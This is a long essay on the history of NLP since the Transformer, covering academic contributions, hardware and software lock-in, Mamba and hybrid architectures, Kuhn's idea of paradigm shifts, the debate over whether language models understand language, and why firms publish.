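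Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before this training. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. At first $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are equal, so both ratios are 1 and the expression is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 1$, the expression falls to $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22.

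The Stanford group tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion weights, and Meta used the method for Llama 3 in 2024. The Stanford experiments were cheap partly because they relied on resources that companies had already paid for. The human rankings came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge many of the results.

A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, made vLLM, which runs finished models for many users at once. While a model writes, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. For a model of 13 billion weights, this takes about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Earlier software reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer, and in the group's tests only 20 to 38 per cent of that memory held useful data. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the answer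 grows, as an operating system does for ordinary programs. In 2023 the group reported that vLLM could serve two to four times as many requests at the same speed, in tests on one to eight GPUs. Amazon has since used vLLM in its shopping assistant, and Red Hat sells a supported version.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system gets the description of a problem and the project's code, writes a change, and passes if the project's own tests then succeed. Collecting the problems did not require expensive training. In 2023 the best system solved 1.96 per cent of them. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to check a subset and published 500 problems, and the leading companies then used scores on that subset to advertise their models. By November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had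 scored above 80 per cent on the subset, so it no longer separates the best systems well.

These four successes were chosen in hindsight, so they are weak evidence of how often academic work reaches companies. Closed laboratories don't publish what their systems contain, and they may have had their own versions of some of these methods. The four projects also came mostly from a few famous, well-funded universities. Still, they show that a shortage of GPUs has not kept academics out of the engineering of large models. Several of the projects reduced the amount of computing needed, a problem that researchers with few GPUs have good reason to work on.

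### Are academic papers more original?

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares the citations and novelty of AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. It groups the papers by whether their authors all worked in academia, all worked in industry, or came from both.

To measure novelty, they looked at which venues a paper cites together. For each pair of venues they calculated how often it occurs beyond what chance would produce:

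$$z=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A random reshuffling of references might pair a radiology journal with a statistics conference 80 times, give or take 10. If real papers pair them 50 times, the score is −3, so the pair is unusual. Two NLP conferences would get a high positive score. A paper counts as novel if the most unusual tenth of its pairs have very low scores.

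Company papers from 2015 were 74 per cent more likely than academic ones to be among the most-cited tenth five years later, but academic papers were more novel, with a median score 2.8 times that of company papers in 2020. Both differences remained after Liang and colleagues adjusted for field, team size and the authors' earlier record. With these adjustments, company papers had roughly 20 per cent more citations than academic ones three years on, and joint papers nearly 40 per cent more, assuming the study's model uses natural logarithms. Joint teams whose first and last authors worked in industry wrote highly cited but conventional papers, while those with academics in those positions wrote more novel but less cited ones.

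The split was more lopsided for leading models. Of 173 notable language and vision models, industry teams produced 25 in 2022 and academic teams produced two.

The study's novelty measure is based on unusual references, which do not always indicate a new idea. One of its examples of a highly novel paper applies Bayesian neural networks to chest X-rays, an uncommon combination that need not change how other researchers work. The Transformer paper cites mostly machine learning and NLP research and would probably look conventional on this measure. Novelty also differed more between fields than between academia and industry. NLP scored lowest of the five fields, so the advantage academic teams have in AI as a whole may be smaller in NLP.

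The papers in the study also end in 2020, the year of GPT-3, before many academics turned to large language models. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the text of academic and company NLP papers from 2000 to 2022, and the methods, datasets and tools they named. Academic and company research grew more similar over time, particularly after changes of technology, and academia's position as the main source of ideas weakened during those changes. Any lead in novelty that academic NLP had in 2020 has therefore probably narrowed.

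## Is the field locked into the Transformer?

Academic and company research may have grown more alike partly because almost everyone now works on the same kind of network. The Transformer may be the best design anyone has found. But the field's chips, software and habits may also suit it so well that other designs rarely get a fair test.

### The hardware lottery

An idea can beat a better one because it runs well on the machines people already own. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, named this effect and used neural networks as the main example. By 1989 researchers had published the main training method and the convolutional network, yet most of the field ignored deep networks for roughly two more decades. Ordinary processors were too slow for the large matrix multiplications in a deep network because they fetch numbers from memory through a narrow channel. GPUs, designed for graphics,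 do such multiplications quickly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

The tools of the 1980s favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logic, and engineers designed several special computers to run them. Hooker thinks this fit had a lot to do with symbolic AI's long popularity.

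Specialised chips could have the same effect again. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so makers design for operations that companies already use heavily. Hooker's example of a design that may lose out is the capsule network, which recognises images using some unusual operations. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, so it is hard to find out whether the idea works at a large scale. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can also influence chips by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet common, which gives makers a reason to produce it.

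The Transformer partly fits Hooker's account. The 2017 team chose dot products for their speed. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, told Christopher Potts in a Stanford podcast episode that it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest were also the smartest. In the 2018 translation tests, an improved recurrent network matched the Transformer's quality but needed twice as many GPUs, which is consistent with a hardware lottery. On long passages, though, recurrent language models needed many times more arithmetic, not just more time, to predict equally well. Hardware can't explain that gap, although those recurrent models lacked attention.

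### Shared software

In their interviews, Gururaja and colleagues heard about a similar effect, which they call a software lottery. Researchers used to write their own code or use their group's, and one remembered spending about 90 per cent of the time rebuilding methods from other people's papers. Then general frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch took over, followed by Hugging Face's library. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one interviewee said.

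Gururaja and colleagues also counted how often papers in the ACL Anthology mention each software library. Frameworks replaced one another over time, and papers increasingly concentrated on the dominant one. Machine translation researchers had once shared the Moses toolkit, but the newer tools spread across all of NLP. Mentions are a rough measure of use, since some libraries run on top of others.

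Shared tools made it easier to start doing research and, most interviewees thought, to reproduce it. Students could reach a top score within an hour of starting on a problem, and teachers could have people with no computer science background build language applications. The tools also made errors easier to miss. One interviewee had used a popular piece of scoring code that made an unstated assumption about its input, which greatly inflated the scores on a well-cited dataset. Another found out an hour before a deadline that the students had mistakenly split the text into tokens in two different ways. The team decided the results still held and published the paper unchanged.

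Several interviewees described shared software as a kind of hidden funding. A group whose project fits the tools can build on years of existing engineering, while other groups have to do that work themselves. Even the fiercest critics of the programming language Python used it for most of their research, because other languages lacked good NLP toolkits. A rival to the Transformer faces the same problem because it has to beat a design that thousands of people have already made fast and easy to use.

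### Is one architecture good for a science?

In *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), Nic Fishman and Leif Hancox-Li argued against settling on a single architecture. By then Transformers led the main rankings in image recognition and speech as well as language, and many researchers welcomed this as a unification like those in physics. Fishman and Hancox-Li thought the comparison was weak. The kinetic theory of gases unified several separate laws by explaining why they all hold. Transformers can both translate text and label photographs, but this does not explain how they do either, and they may use unrelated mechanisms for the two.

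They also worried that the field would find it hard to change course. Researchers have software, published results and intuitions for neural networks, and would have to build all three again for anything very different. Some of the Transformer's lead came from such accumulated effort. In image recognition, an older convolutional network became competitive with Transformers again after researchers updated it with newer design techniques, much as the improved recurrent translator had in 2018.

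For NLP, the most important argument against relying on one architecture is that the field loses a way to check its results. Scientists trust a result more when different methods agree on it. If a recurrent network and a Transformer both learn from plain text that a verb must agree with a distant subject, the text probably contains enough information to teach the rule. If two Transformers learn it, the Transformer's design may be part of the reason.

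Fishman and Hancox-Li concede that shared tools help researchers in different fields read and use each other's work, and that researchers could find out whether alternatives to the Transformer are better only by investing in them on a similar scale. So they show that the Transformer's lead is larger than its merits justify, but not that the field has missed a better design.

Llion Jones, one of the Transformer's inventors, thinks the field is probably locked in. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reported an October 2025 talk in which he argued that more money and talent had made research narrower. He said anyone doing standard AI research has to assume three or four other groups are working on the same idea, so people rush papers out and avoid risky projects. Jones also recalled that before 2017 researchers kept rearranging the gates and layers of recurrent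 networks for small gains, and that most of this work soon felt pointless. He expects people to conclude one day that Transformers were so good that they stopped the field from looking for something better.

Jones has a commercial interest in this view, because his company, Sakana AI, recruits researchers by promising them freedom to explore. The history also supports him less than he suggests. Attention, the main component of the Transformer, began as an improvement to recurrent networks, so small changes to the dominant design can supply the parts of its successor. Jones told MUFG, a Japanese bank, that Transformer research still had enormous value, but that a breakthrough could reach the same goals far more efficiently.

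People who defend the field's concentration on the Transformer argue that a good general method deserves it. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, told the interview series Redpoint AI that current models were still essentially the 2017 design with minor changes, because the field had found a design that worked well and had no strong reason to leave it. He sees science as moving in leaps followed by long periods of consolidation. Rush, who wanted a new architecture to win, accepted that keeping the design fixed makes other questions easier to study, such as how training scales. Scaling laws, for example, are useful only if the next model resembles the last.

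This defence is convincing for engineering, where the aim is a system that works, but weaker over the long run. Rush described a loop in which chipmakers build the Transformer into their hardware because it works, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He thought this was probably the fastest way to larger models in the short term but harmful in the long term.

### The cost of long texts

The Transformer's best-known weakness is handling long texts, and the companies that run large models have a strong financial reason to fix it. Self-attention compares every pair of words, so a text of a million words needs 10¹² comparisons in each head. A decoder's mask rules out half of them, but a network with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads, and keys of 128 numbers, would still need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for the comparisons alone. Processing that one text would therefore take more than a third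 of the compute used to train the base Transformer in 2017.

Better code such as FlashAttention makes attention's comparisons faster but does not reduce their number. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computing time for self-attention must grow with the square of the input's length. The proof assumes an unproved conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. If the conjecture holds, avoiding this growth requires computing something other than full attention.

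### A fixed-size memory

The most influential alternative came from universities. In December 2023 Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton University published Mamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it reads the text in order and keeps a state, but its update uses only multiplication and addition:

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current word and $h_t$ is the state. The simple form matters because any two steps in a row combine into one step of the same form:

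$$h_2=(a_2a_1)\,h_0+(a_2b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

Mamba is a recurrent model, but a GPU can combine all neighbouring pairs of its steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 words therefore takes about 20 rounds instead of 1,024 steps in a row, which removes the main reason for abandoning recurrence in 2017.

Gu had helped develop an earlier state-space model, S4, which used the same $a$ and $b$ for every word. Mamba computes them from each word, so the network can learn what to keep. Suppose the inputs for "river", "by" and "the" are 10, 2 and 3, the state starts at 0, and each step mixes the old state with the new input. If each input gets a weight of 0.5 and the old state gets the rest, the state goes from 5 to 3.5 to 3.25, and the contribution of "river" soon fades. If the network gives "river" a weight of 0.9 and the other two 0.01, the state goes from 9 to 8.93 to 8.87.

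Gu and Dao's largest Mamba language model, with about 3 billion weights, performed about as well as Transformers twice its size, and Mamba could generate text up to five times as fast. ICLR still rejected the paper. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees had complained that papers which break with the current approach get bad reviews, but a single rejection is weak evidence of this, since ICLR rejects most submissions. In *Could State Space Models Kill Large Language Models?*, Palazzolo considered state space models perhaps the most promising challenger to the Transformer.

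Mamba saves work by storing a fixed amount of information and discarding the rest. Each layer of that largest model keeps 81,920 numbers, however long the text. An attention layer of the same width stores a key and a value for each word, 5,120 numbers in all, so it reaches that total after 16 words and holds about 5 billion numbers after a million. The fixed limit is a disadvantage when a model reads a long list of names and telephone numbers and then has to give one person's number, because it could be asked for any of them. In 2024 researchers at Harvard University ran such a test, and Transformers found telephone numbers in lists that were too long for Mamba models of similar size.

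### Mixing the two

Several companies now use a cheap mechanism in most layers and full attention in the rest, which can still look up exact details.

| Model | Maker | Date | Cheaper mechanism | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax, China | January 2025 | Linear attention | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | Linear attention | 1 in 4 |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM, United States | October 2025 | Mamba-2 | 1 in 10 |
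| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, China | October 2025 | Linear attention | 1 in 4 |

Linear attention is the simplified form that Schmidhuber's group had linked to the fast weight programmers of 1991, and overlapping keys interfere with each other in its table $W$ too. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear reduce this interference with a method that the same group proposed in 2021. Before storing a new pair, the program checks what the table already returns for the key and adds only the difference:

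$$W \leftarrow W+\beta\,(v-Wk)\,k^T$$

In the "River banks flood" example, when "flood" arrives, the table returns (10, 10) for its key, but its value is (5, 5). With $\beta = 0.5$, the correction makes the table return exactly (5, 5) for "flood". For "River", whose stored value is (10, 0), the table then returns (7.5, −2.5), an error half as large as it would be without the correction.

Moonshot AI ran the cleanest test. It trained Kimi Linear and a full-attention model of the same size in the same way, and Kimi Linear did better on Moonshot's benchmarks while generating text up to six times as fast after a million-token input. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next beat an older model at less than a tenth of the training cost. But Qwen3-Next also used a mixture of experts and the older model did not, so linear attention doesn't account for all of the improvement. IBM mainly advertised memory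 savings of more than 70 per cent on long inputs.

MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention for its next main model, M2, in October 2025. Its engineers said that their linear attention had looked fine on common benchmarks but did worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and that its software was less mature. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was due to quality and how much to the software lottery.

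The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose GPUs helped the Transformer become dominant, also combines Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron 3 models. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, contrasts Nemotron 3 Ultra with Meta's Llama 3, a clean stack of identical Transformer blocks, and lists attention variants now in use, including compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention. In sliding-window attention, each word draws only on a fixed number of words before it. This development points against Frankle's argument that successful designs get simpler over time.

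The field is not locked into full attention in every layer. Ideas from Mamba and linear attention reached large commercial models in less than two years. The field has been much slower to give up attention altogether, and the Harvard test suggests that this is for technical reasons as well as out of habit.

### Writing many words at once

A text diffusion model starts with a rough or blank version of a whole passage and improves many positions in each pass. It might need only ten or twenty passes to produce 100 tokens, while an ordinary decoder needs 100. Brodsky's *Diffusion models challenge GPT as next-generation AI emerges* describes how one such model, Mercury, refines entire phrases at once. Mercury comes from Inception, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers.

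Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Hiner (2026) writes in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that the model produces about 1,000 tokens a second and matches the low- and mid-tier models of Anthropic and OpenAI. It costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 35 cents per million output tokens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inception's Mercury 3* that it beat OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna. It does not match the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

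*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) had warned that chips tuned to Transformers might hold text diffusion back. Mercury's speed suggests that this warning was too strong, and one reason is that text diffusion does not need a new kind of network. Inception built its first Mercury models from Transformer layers and ran them on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. It used diffusion in place of next-word prediction, which GPT had brought to the Transformer.

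In *Beyond Standard LLMs* (2025), Raschka found that the best models were still decoders that write one token at a time and use versions of the original attention mechanism. In August 2026 every major large language model on the market was still built on the Transformer, according to MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*. Start-ups were trying sparse attention, diffusion and brain-inspired networks, and one of them had beaten the top models at solving complex puzzles.

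### The Frankle–Rush bet

Frankle and Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best scores on most NLP benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle said yes and Rush said no. The terms appear in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet.

Rush made the bet because of S4, the forerunner of Mamba, and because a review of five years of Transformer research had turned up no important change to the core design. He wanted to believe that someone like Gu, in a laboratory with a small budget, could invent something radically new. But in late 2022 he told Stanford's podcast that he expected to lose. Anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead and collect the chips and data, so they avoid big design changes even if a better design exists.

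With less than a month to go, Frankle is very likely to win. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a nearly identical question in May 2024, and in November 2025 its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98 per cent. Traders on Manifold put it at only 64 per cent in April 2026. Their figure is less reliable because they bet play money in a small market, but they may also have been unsure what "Transformer-like" means.

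The proposition does not define the term. According to one trader, Rush said a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are Transformers. Rush was unsure about diffusion models made of Transformer layers and said he would have to ask Frankle. A model with linear attention in three quarters of its layers is a harder case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them already uses such a design.

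## Was it a paradigm shift?

When nearly everyone in a field works on one design, with shared tools and tests, the field looks much like what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). NLP researchers more often use another of his phrases, "paradigm shift", to describe the years after 2017, and they disagree about whether it fits.

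Some of that disagreement is about what "paradigm" means. Sun and colleagues use it for the format of a task. They list seven paradigms, at least five of which a program can use to find the names in a sentence, and nobody has to reject one to use another. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed used the word for the changes of method that start a new cycle of work every few years. Kuhn used it loosely too. In a 1969 postscript, he reported that a sympathetic reader had found at least 22 different uses of it in his book.

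### Kuhn's account

In Kuhn's main sense, a paradigm is an achievement that other scientists take as their model, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Franklin's work on electricity. It must be impressive enough to draw them away from competing approaches, and it must leave them plenty of problems to solve. Students learn a field from such examples, and researchers who learned from the same ones seldom argue about fundamentals. They work on the problems the paradigm leaves open, and Kuhn calls this work normal science.

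Scientists resolve most anomalies, which are results that do not fit the current paradigm, by ordinary means. If an important one persists, the field may enter a crisis, in which researchers try almost anything, complain openly, turn to philosophy and thought experiments, and argue about the basics. A revolution occurs when an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one, in whole or in part.

A revolution also changes which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Chemists before Lavoisier expected a theory to explain why some substances are acidic and others metallic. The theory of phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of everything that burns, partly did this by explaining why metals resemble one another. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston and could no longer explain the resemblance, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count this as a failure. Kuhn concluded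 that no neutral standard can settle such a change. Each side judges by the standards of its own paradigm, so the two sides "talk through each other".

### Which achievement did researchers copy?

Few academics saw the Transformer paper as a model to follow when it came out. Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine that it had passed him by, and that it still reads as very understated. Ray Mooney found it interesting but no immediate breakthrough. R. Thomas McCoy's research team discussed that summer whether to look into Transformers and decided they were a passing fad. But Nazneen Rajani, then Mooney's student, remembered thinking that the paper looked like a turning point.

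BERT fits Kuhn's description better. It beat earlier systems on many tasks at once, and it left researchers plenty of obvious problems to work on, because anyone could download it and try it on another task. Kuhn suggested that historians might detect a revolution from a change in citations, and nearly half of the Anthology's 2021 papers cited BERT. But by that measure, GloVe would also count as a revolution, only two years earlier.

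Zhu and Rzeszotarski measured how fast the favourite model changed. They used a language model to find candidate model names in titles and abstracts, checked the names, and then used a program to count mentions of 103 models in the papers they had searched for the term "language model". The table gives each group's share of all these mentions at two conferences.

| Group | EMNLP 2020 | EMNLP 2023 |
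|---|---|---|
| BERT and models based on it | 55% | 25% |
| GPT and models based on it | 5% | 30% |
| Recurrent networks | 20% | 2% |

The models mentioned at two consecutive conferences usually overlapped by 71 to 86 per cent, but the overlap fell to 24 to 31 per cent for conferences three years apart. By contrast, Kuhn's paradigms in optics lasted for generations.

The change was also uneven. In the quarter of papers that used the term "language model" most, BERT's share of mentions fell from 56 to 19 per cent over the same three years. In the quarter that used it least, excluding papers that never used it, BERT's share stayed above 40 per cent. Kuhn wrote in his postscript that a revolution happens to a particular community, perhaps of fewer than 25 people, and need not look like one to anybody else. In that sense, there may have been a revolution among people who study language models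 that people who use them as tools barely noticed.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare the term "language model" to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one, because the name stayed the same while the models it referred to changed. Papers that used the term also used it more often. The average paper contained it 4.3 times at ACL 2020 and about 27 times at EMNLP 2023. Growth in the share of papers using the term would have raised the average only to about 10. Mentions of particular models did not rise to match, so authors were making more statements about language models in general.

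The change in how researchers used the term "language model" partly resembles one of Kuhn's best examples, the change in the meaning of "mass" between Newton and Einstein. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can be converted into energy. But BERT and GPT-3 are both networks that learn by predicting words, so researchers had changed their standard example of a language model more than their idea of one.

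### The crisis came afterwards

NLP was not in crisis before June 2017. Researchers were reducing the known weaknesses of recurrent networks with familiar methods, including attention. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) classified the citations in the ACL Anthology by function and concluded that NLP was becoming a "rapid discovery science", in which researchers agree enough about methods to move on to new problems without contesting old results. It attributed this growing agreement to shared evaluations and statistical methods. The evidence is suggestive at best, because one of the changes in the data coincided with a new rule that let authors list unlimited references.

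There was some discontent, but it was about neural networks in general. Ellie Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that the academics at Google's New York workshop already felt neural networks were taking over, and that their main reaction to the Transformer was "This is all just hacks." That dispute had started several years earlier, when neural networks began to displace statistical methods.

The symptoms of crisis that Kuhn described appeared in NLP from 2020 on. Christopher Callison-Burch described his first experience of GPT-3 as a "career-existential crisis". Julian Michael called NLP in 2022 "already a field in crisis", even before ChatGPT. At EMNLP that December, someone asked whether it would be the last NLP conference.

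Kuhn thought the order was usually the reverse, with the crisis before the new paradigm, but he allowed exceptions. Thomas Young published his wave theory of light when the trouble in optics was barely noticeable, though the trouble became an international scandal within a decade. In the postscript, Kuhn also accepted that a crisis can begin outside the community that suffers it, for instance when another specialty produces a new instrument. This fits NLP well. Sam Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the industry groups behind much of the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP, which saw them as outsiders. Kuhn thought the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or new to the field. That fits GPT-3 better than the Transformer, since Vaswani had worked on neural translation for years.

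The cause of the crisis fits Kuhn's account less well. In his examples, the old methods keep failing on problems they ought to solve, whereas in NLP the old problems suddenly became easy. Callison-Burch felt that GPT-3 could do the classical tasks in one shot, but he was not dealing with a failed theory. Researchers worried about what was left for them to do, and only some of them thought the field had been wrong about language.

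### Do language models understand language?

The argument over whether language models understand language is the best test of whether NLP's standards changed, because the two sides disagreed about what a successful system must achieve. It began on Twitter, where Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, kept meeting people who insisted that the models do understand. One such exchange was about using BERT to recover the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, suggested writing a peer-reviewed paper to settle the matter, but Bender told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not end the argument.

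Bender and Koller's 2020 paper is built on a thought experiment, one of the devices that Kuhn associated with crises. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and then takes one person's place. It manages small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

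Michael replied with a blog post as long as a paper, after Bender had read a draft and corrected some misunderstandings. GPT-3 came out the same summer.

The octopus argument combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to know about the world. Better models have made this much harder to defend, though most of them have also learned from pictures or people's ratings. The definition is that understanding means connecting words with things and with what speakers intend. Good output can't refute this definition, because the octopus also produced good output for a while. Someone who defines understanding by what a system can do will find the same output convincing. This is very close to what Kuhn meant by two sides talking through each other.

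In 2021 the argument widened to include the models' size and costs. Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, had asked Bender for papers about the downsides of ever larger models, and the two wrote one with colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its title compares language models to parrots that string words together by probability. Kalika Bali thought the paper raised points the field needed to consider, but she disliked how the whole community split into sides for and against it, and she left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw teachers she admired on opposite sides and did not know which to join.

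Neither side won, so the dispute is poor evidence that one standard replaced another. Most researchers had never required a system to understand anything, and the field had used scores such as BLEU for decades without settling how they related to meaning. In Kuhn's account, scientists keep away from philosophy during normal science and return to it in a crisis. That happened here, but researchers kept their old standard, a score on a benchmark.

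### What researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured these divisions through the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with each of 32 disputed statements, or decline to judge, but they could not give a neutral answer. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Two of the organisers, including Bowman, had taken part in the quarrels of those years, but the organisers left "understand" undefined to avoid favouring a side.

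The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of ACL members, while people in China made up 3 per cent of respondents and 9 per cent of members. More than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, where much of the quarrel had taken place.

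| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

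Researchers were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, and they were aware of the split. Agreement was 61 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe, and 58 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women. Americans were over-represented, which probably raised overall agreement. When the statement described a model that also learned from images or other senses, 67 per cent agreed.

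Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues expected scaling to be enough, when only one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion did not reflect most researchers' views. Half of respondents believed that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar trees. And 61 per cent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. The organisers found this surprising, since the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to take hardly any.

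NLP had plenty of the open discontent that Kuhn listed among the signs of crisis. In the survey, two thirds of respondents doubted the value of most NLP research, and 74 per cent thought private firms had too much influence on the field. That share was 82 per cent among academics and 58 per cent among people in industry. A single survey cannot show whether such complaints were new. This one also closed five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it reflects what people believed while the sides were still forming. Liam Dugan, who read the survey's statements at his first ACL conference, dismissed the believers in scaling as crazy before ChatGPT came out.

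### Lost questions and an old principle

When Quanta Magazine asked its speakers in 2025 whether large language models were a paradigm shift, Potts gave the answer closest to Kuhn's text. He said the hallmark of such a shift is that people stop asking questions they used to think important, and he gave his own former subject, sentiment classification, as an example. The topic counts partly support him. Translation and parsing lost share, but their decline began before the Transformer could have had any effect.

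Anna Rogers argued that there was no paradigm shift. Since the word vectors of 2013, she said, the premise has been to learn something from a large amount of text in the hope that it will help with something else, and this has stayed the same while architectures, fashions and public attitudes have changed. Pre-training began on recurrent networks, which supports her argument. But her answer covers only the method. Kuhn's paradigms also determine which questions are worth asking, and GPT-3 had led Rogers herself to give up an idea for a benchmark.

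The old principle did not predict that a person could type an instruction into a language model and get a continuation that carried it out. Tal Linzen said he would not have believed this even five years earlier. Learning from large amounts of text was an old idea, but using one interface for nearly every task was new, and it came with scale and instruction training.

McCoy saw both change and continuity. Some questions about language once left to philosophical debate can now be tested in experiments, which McCoy called a big paradigm shift. But many researchers still make a dataset, apply a neural network to it and see what happens, as researchers did ten years ago, only with bigger datasets and networks. In a 2025 study of what papers contribute, Pramanick and colleagues also found continuity, with contributions of datasets and methods rising steadily since the 1990s.

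An earlier study by the same group, *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2023), looked for the causes of change. It applied a causal discovery algorithm, which tries to work out from observed data alone which quantities influence which others, to the ACL Anthology. The study found that tasks and methods were the main drivers of research topics, followed by datasets, while metrics had very little effect. If that is right, NLP changes direction when someone finds a new method or a new problem, and seldom because people change how they measure results. However, the study could only weigh causes that appear in papers, so it provides little evidence about the influence of chips or company money.

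Others thought the biggest change was social. Jeff Mitchell of the University of Sussex felt that corporate interests had changed how the field works, and Pavlick noticed that authors now often choose titles to attract journalists and Silicon Valley enthusiasts. Kuhn's criteria are little help with such claims, because he deliberately left economic and social conditions almost entirely out of his book, though he thought they mattered. Bender agreed that there had been an enormous shift towards using chatbots for everything, but called it a dead end.

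The Transformer most clearly fails Kuhn's requirement that a new paradigm be incompatible with the old one. Kuhn argued that a physicist who accepts Einstein's theory has to admit that Newton's was wrong, but a researcher can use a Transformer without rejecting earlier models. Recurrent networks still work as they did in 2016, and the best translation systems in Google's 2018 comparison combined the two designs. Researchers do disagree about whether a system needs built-in knowledge of language, but the same person can be on both sides. Mooney still considers the Transformer the wrong model of how to process language, and says he did not realise what it could do with enough data. The stronger candidate for a revolution is therefore the arrival of large general-purpose models between 2020 and 2022, when researchers started to abandon whole lines of work and argue about fundamentals.

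## Why did companies publish, and what happened as they published less?

Companies made the large general-purpose models that unsettled NLP after 2020, and they did not release the weights of the best-known ones. Google had shared the Transformer more openly. Its team put the paper online on 12 June 2017 and released the code, so competitors could read both.

### What does a company get from publishing?

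In *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued, in part, that a company can't use other people's science without scientists of its own. It needs them to recognise which results matter, and outsiders talk more readily to people who have something to offer in return. Rosenberg compared in-house research to a ticket of admission to an information network. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gave its name to a firm's ability to see the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. That ability depends largely on what the firm's staff already know.

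These arguments explain why a firm would do research, but they don't explain as well why it would publish, since it could read other people's papers without writing its own. Firms publish partly because researchers build careers on published papers, and many would rather not work where they can't publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that young biologists had received and found that firms that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower pay, so permission to publish in effect took the place of some of the pay.

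Both explanations fit Google in 2017. The Transformer team had built its design mostly from published parts, many of them from universities, and had recruited from universities too. Google also had little revenue to lose by publishing. It earned its money from search advertising, Google Translate was free, and hardly anybody was selling general language models. Google soon benefited from work that built on the paper. OpenAI built GPT on the Transformer in June 2018, and four months later Google's BERT used GPT's method of fine-tuning a pre-trained Transformer. This account is based on Google's circumstances, not on any statement by the managers who approved the paper.

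### What the patent covers

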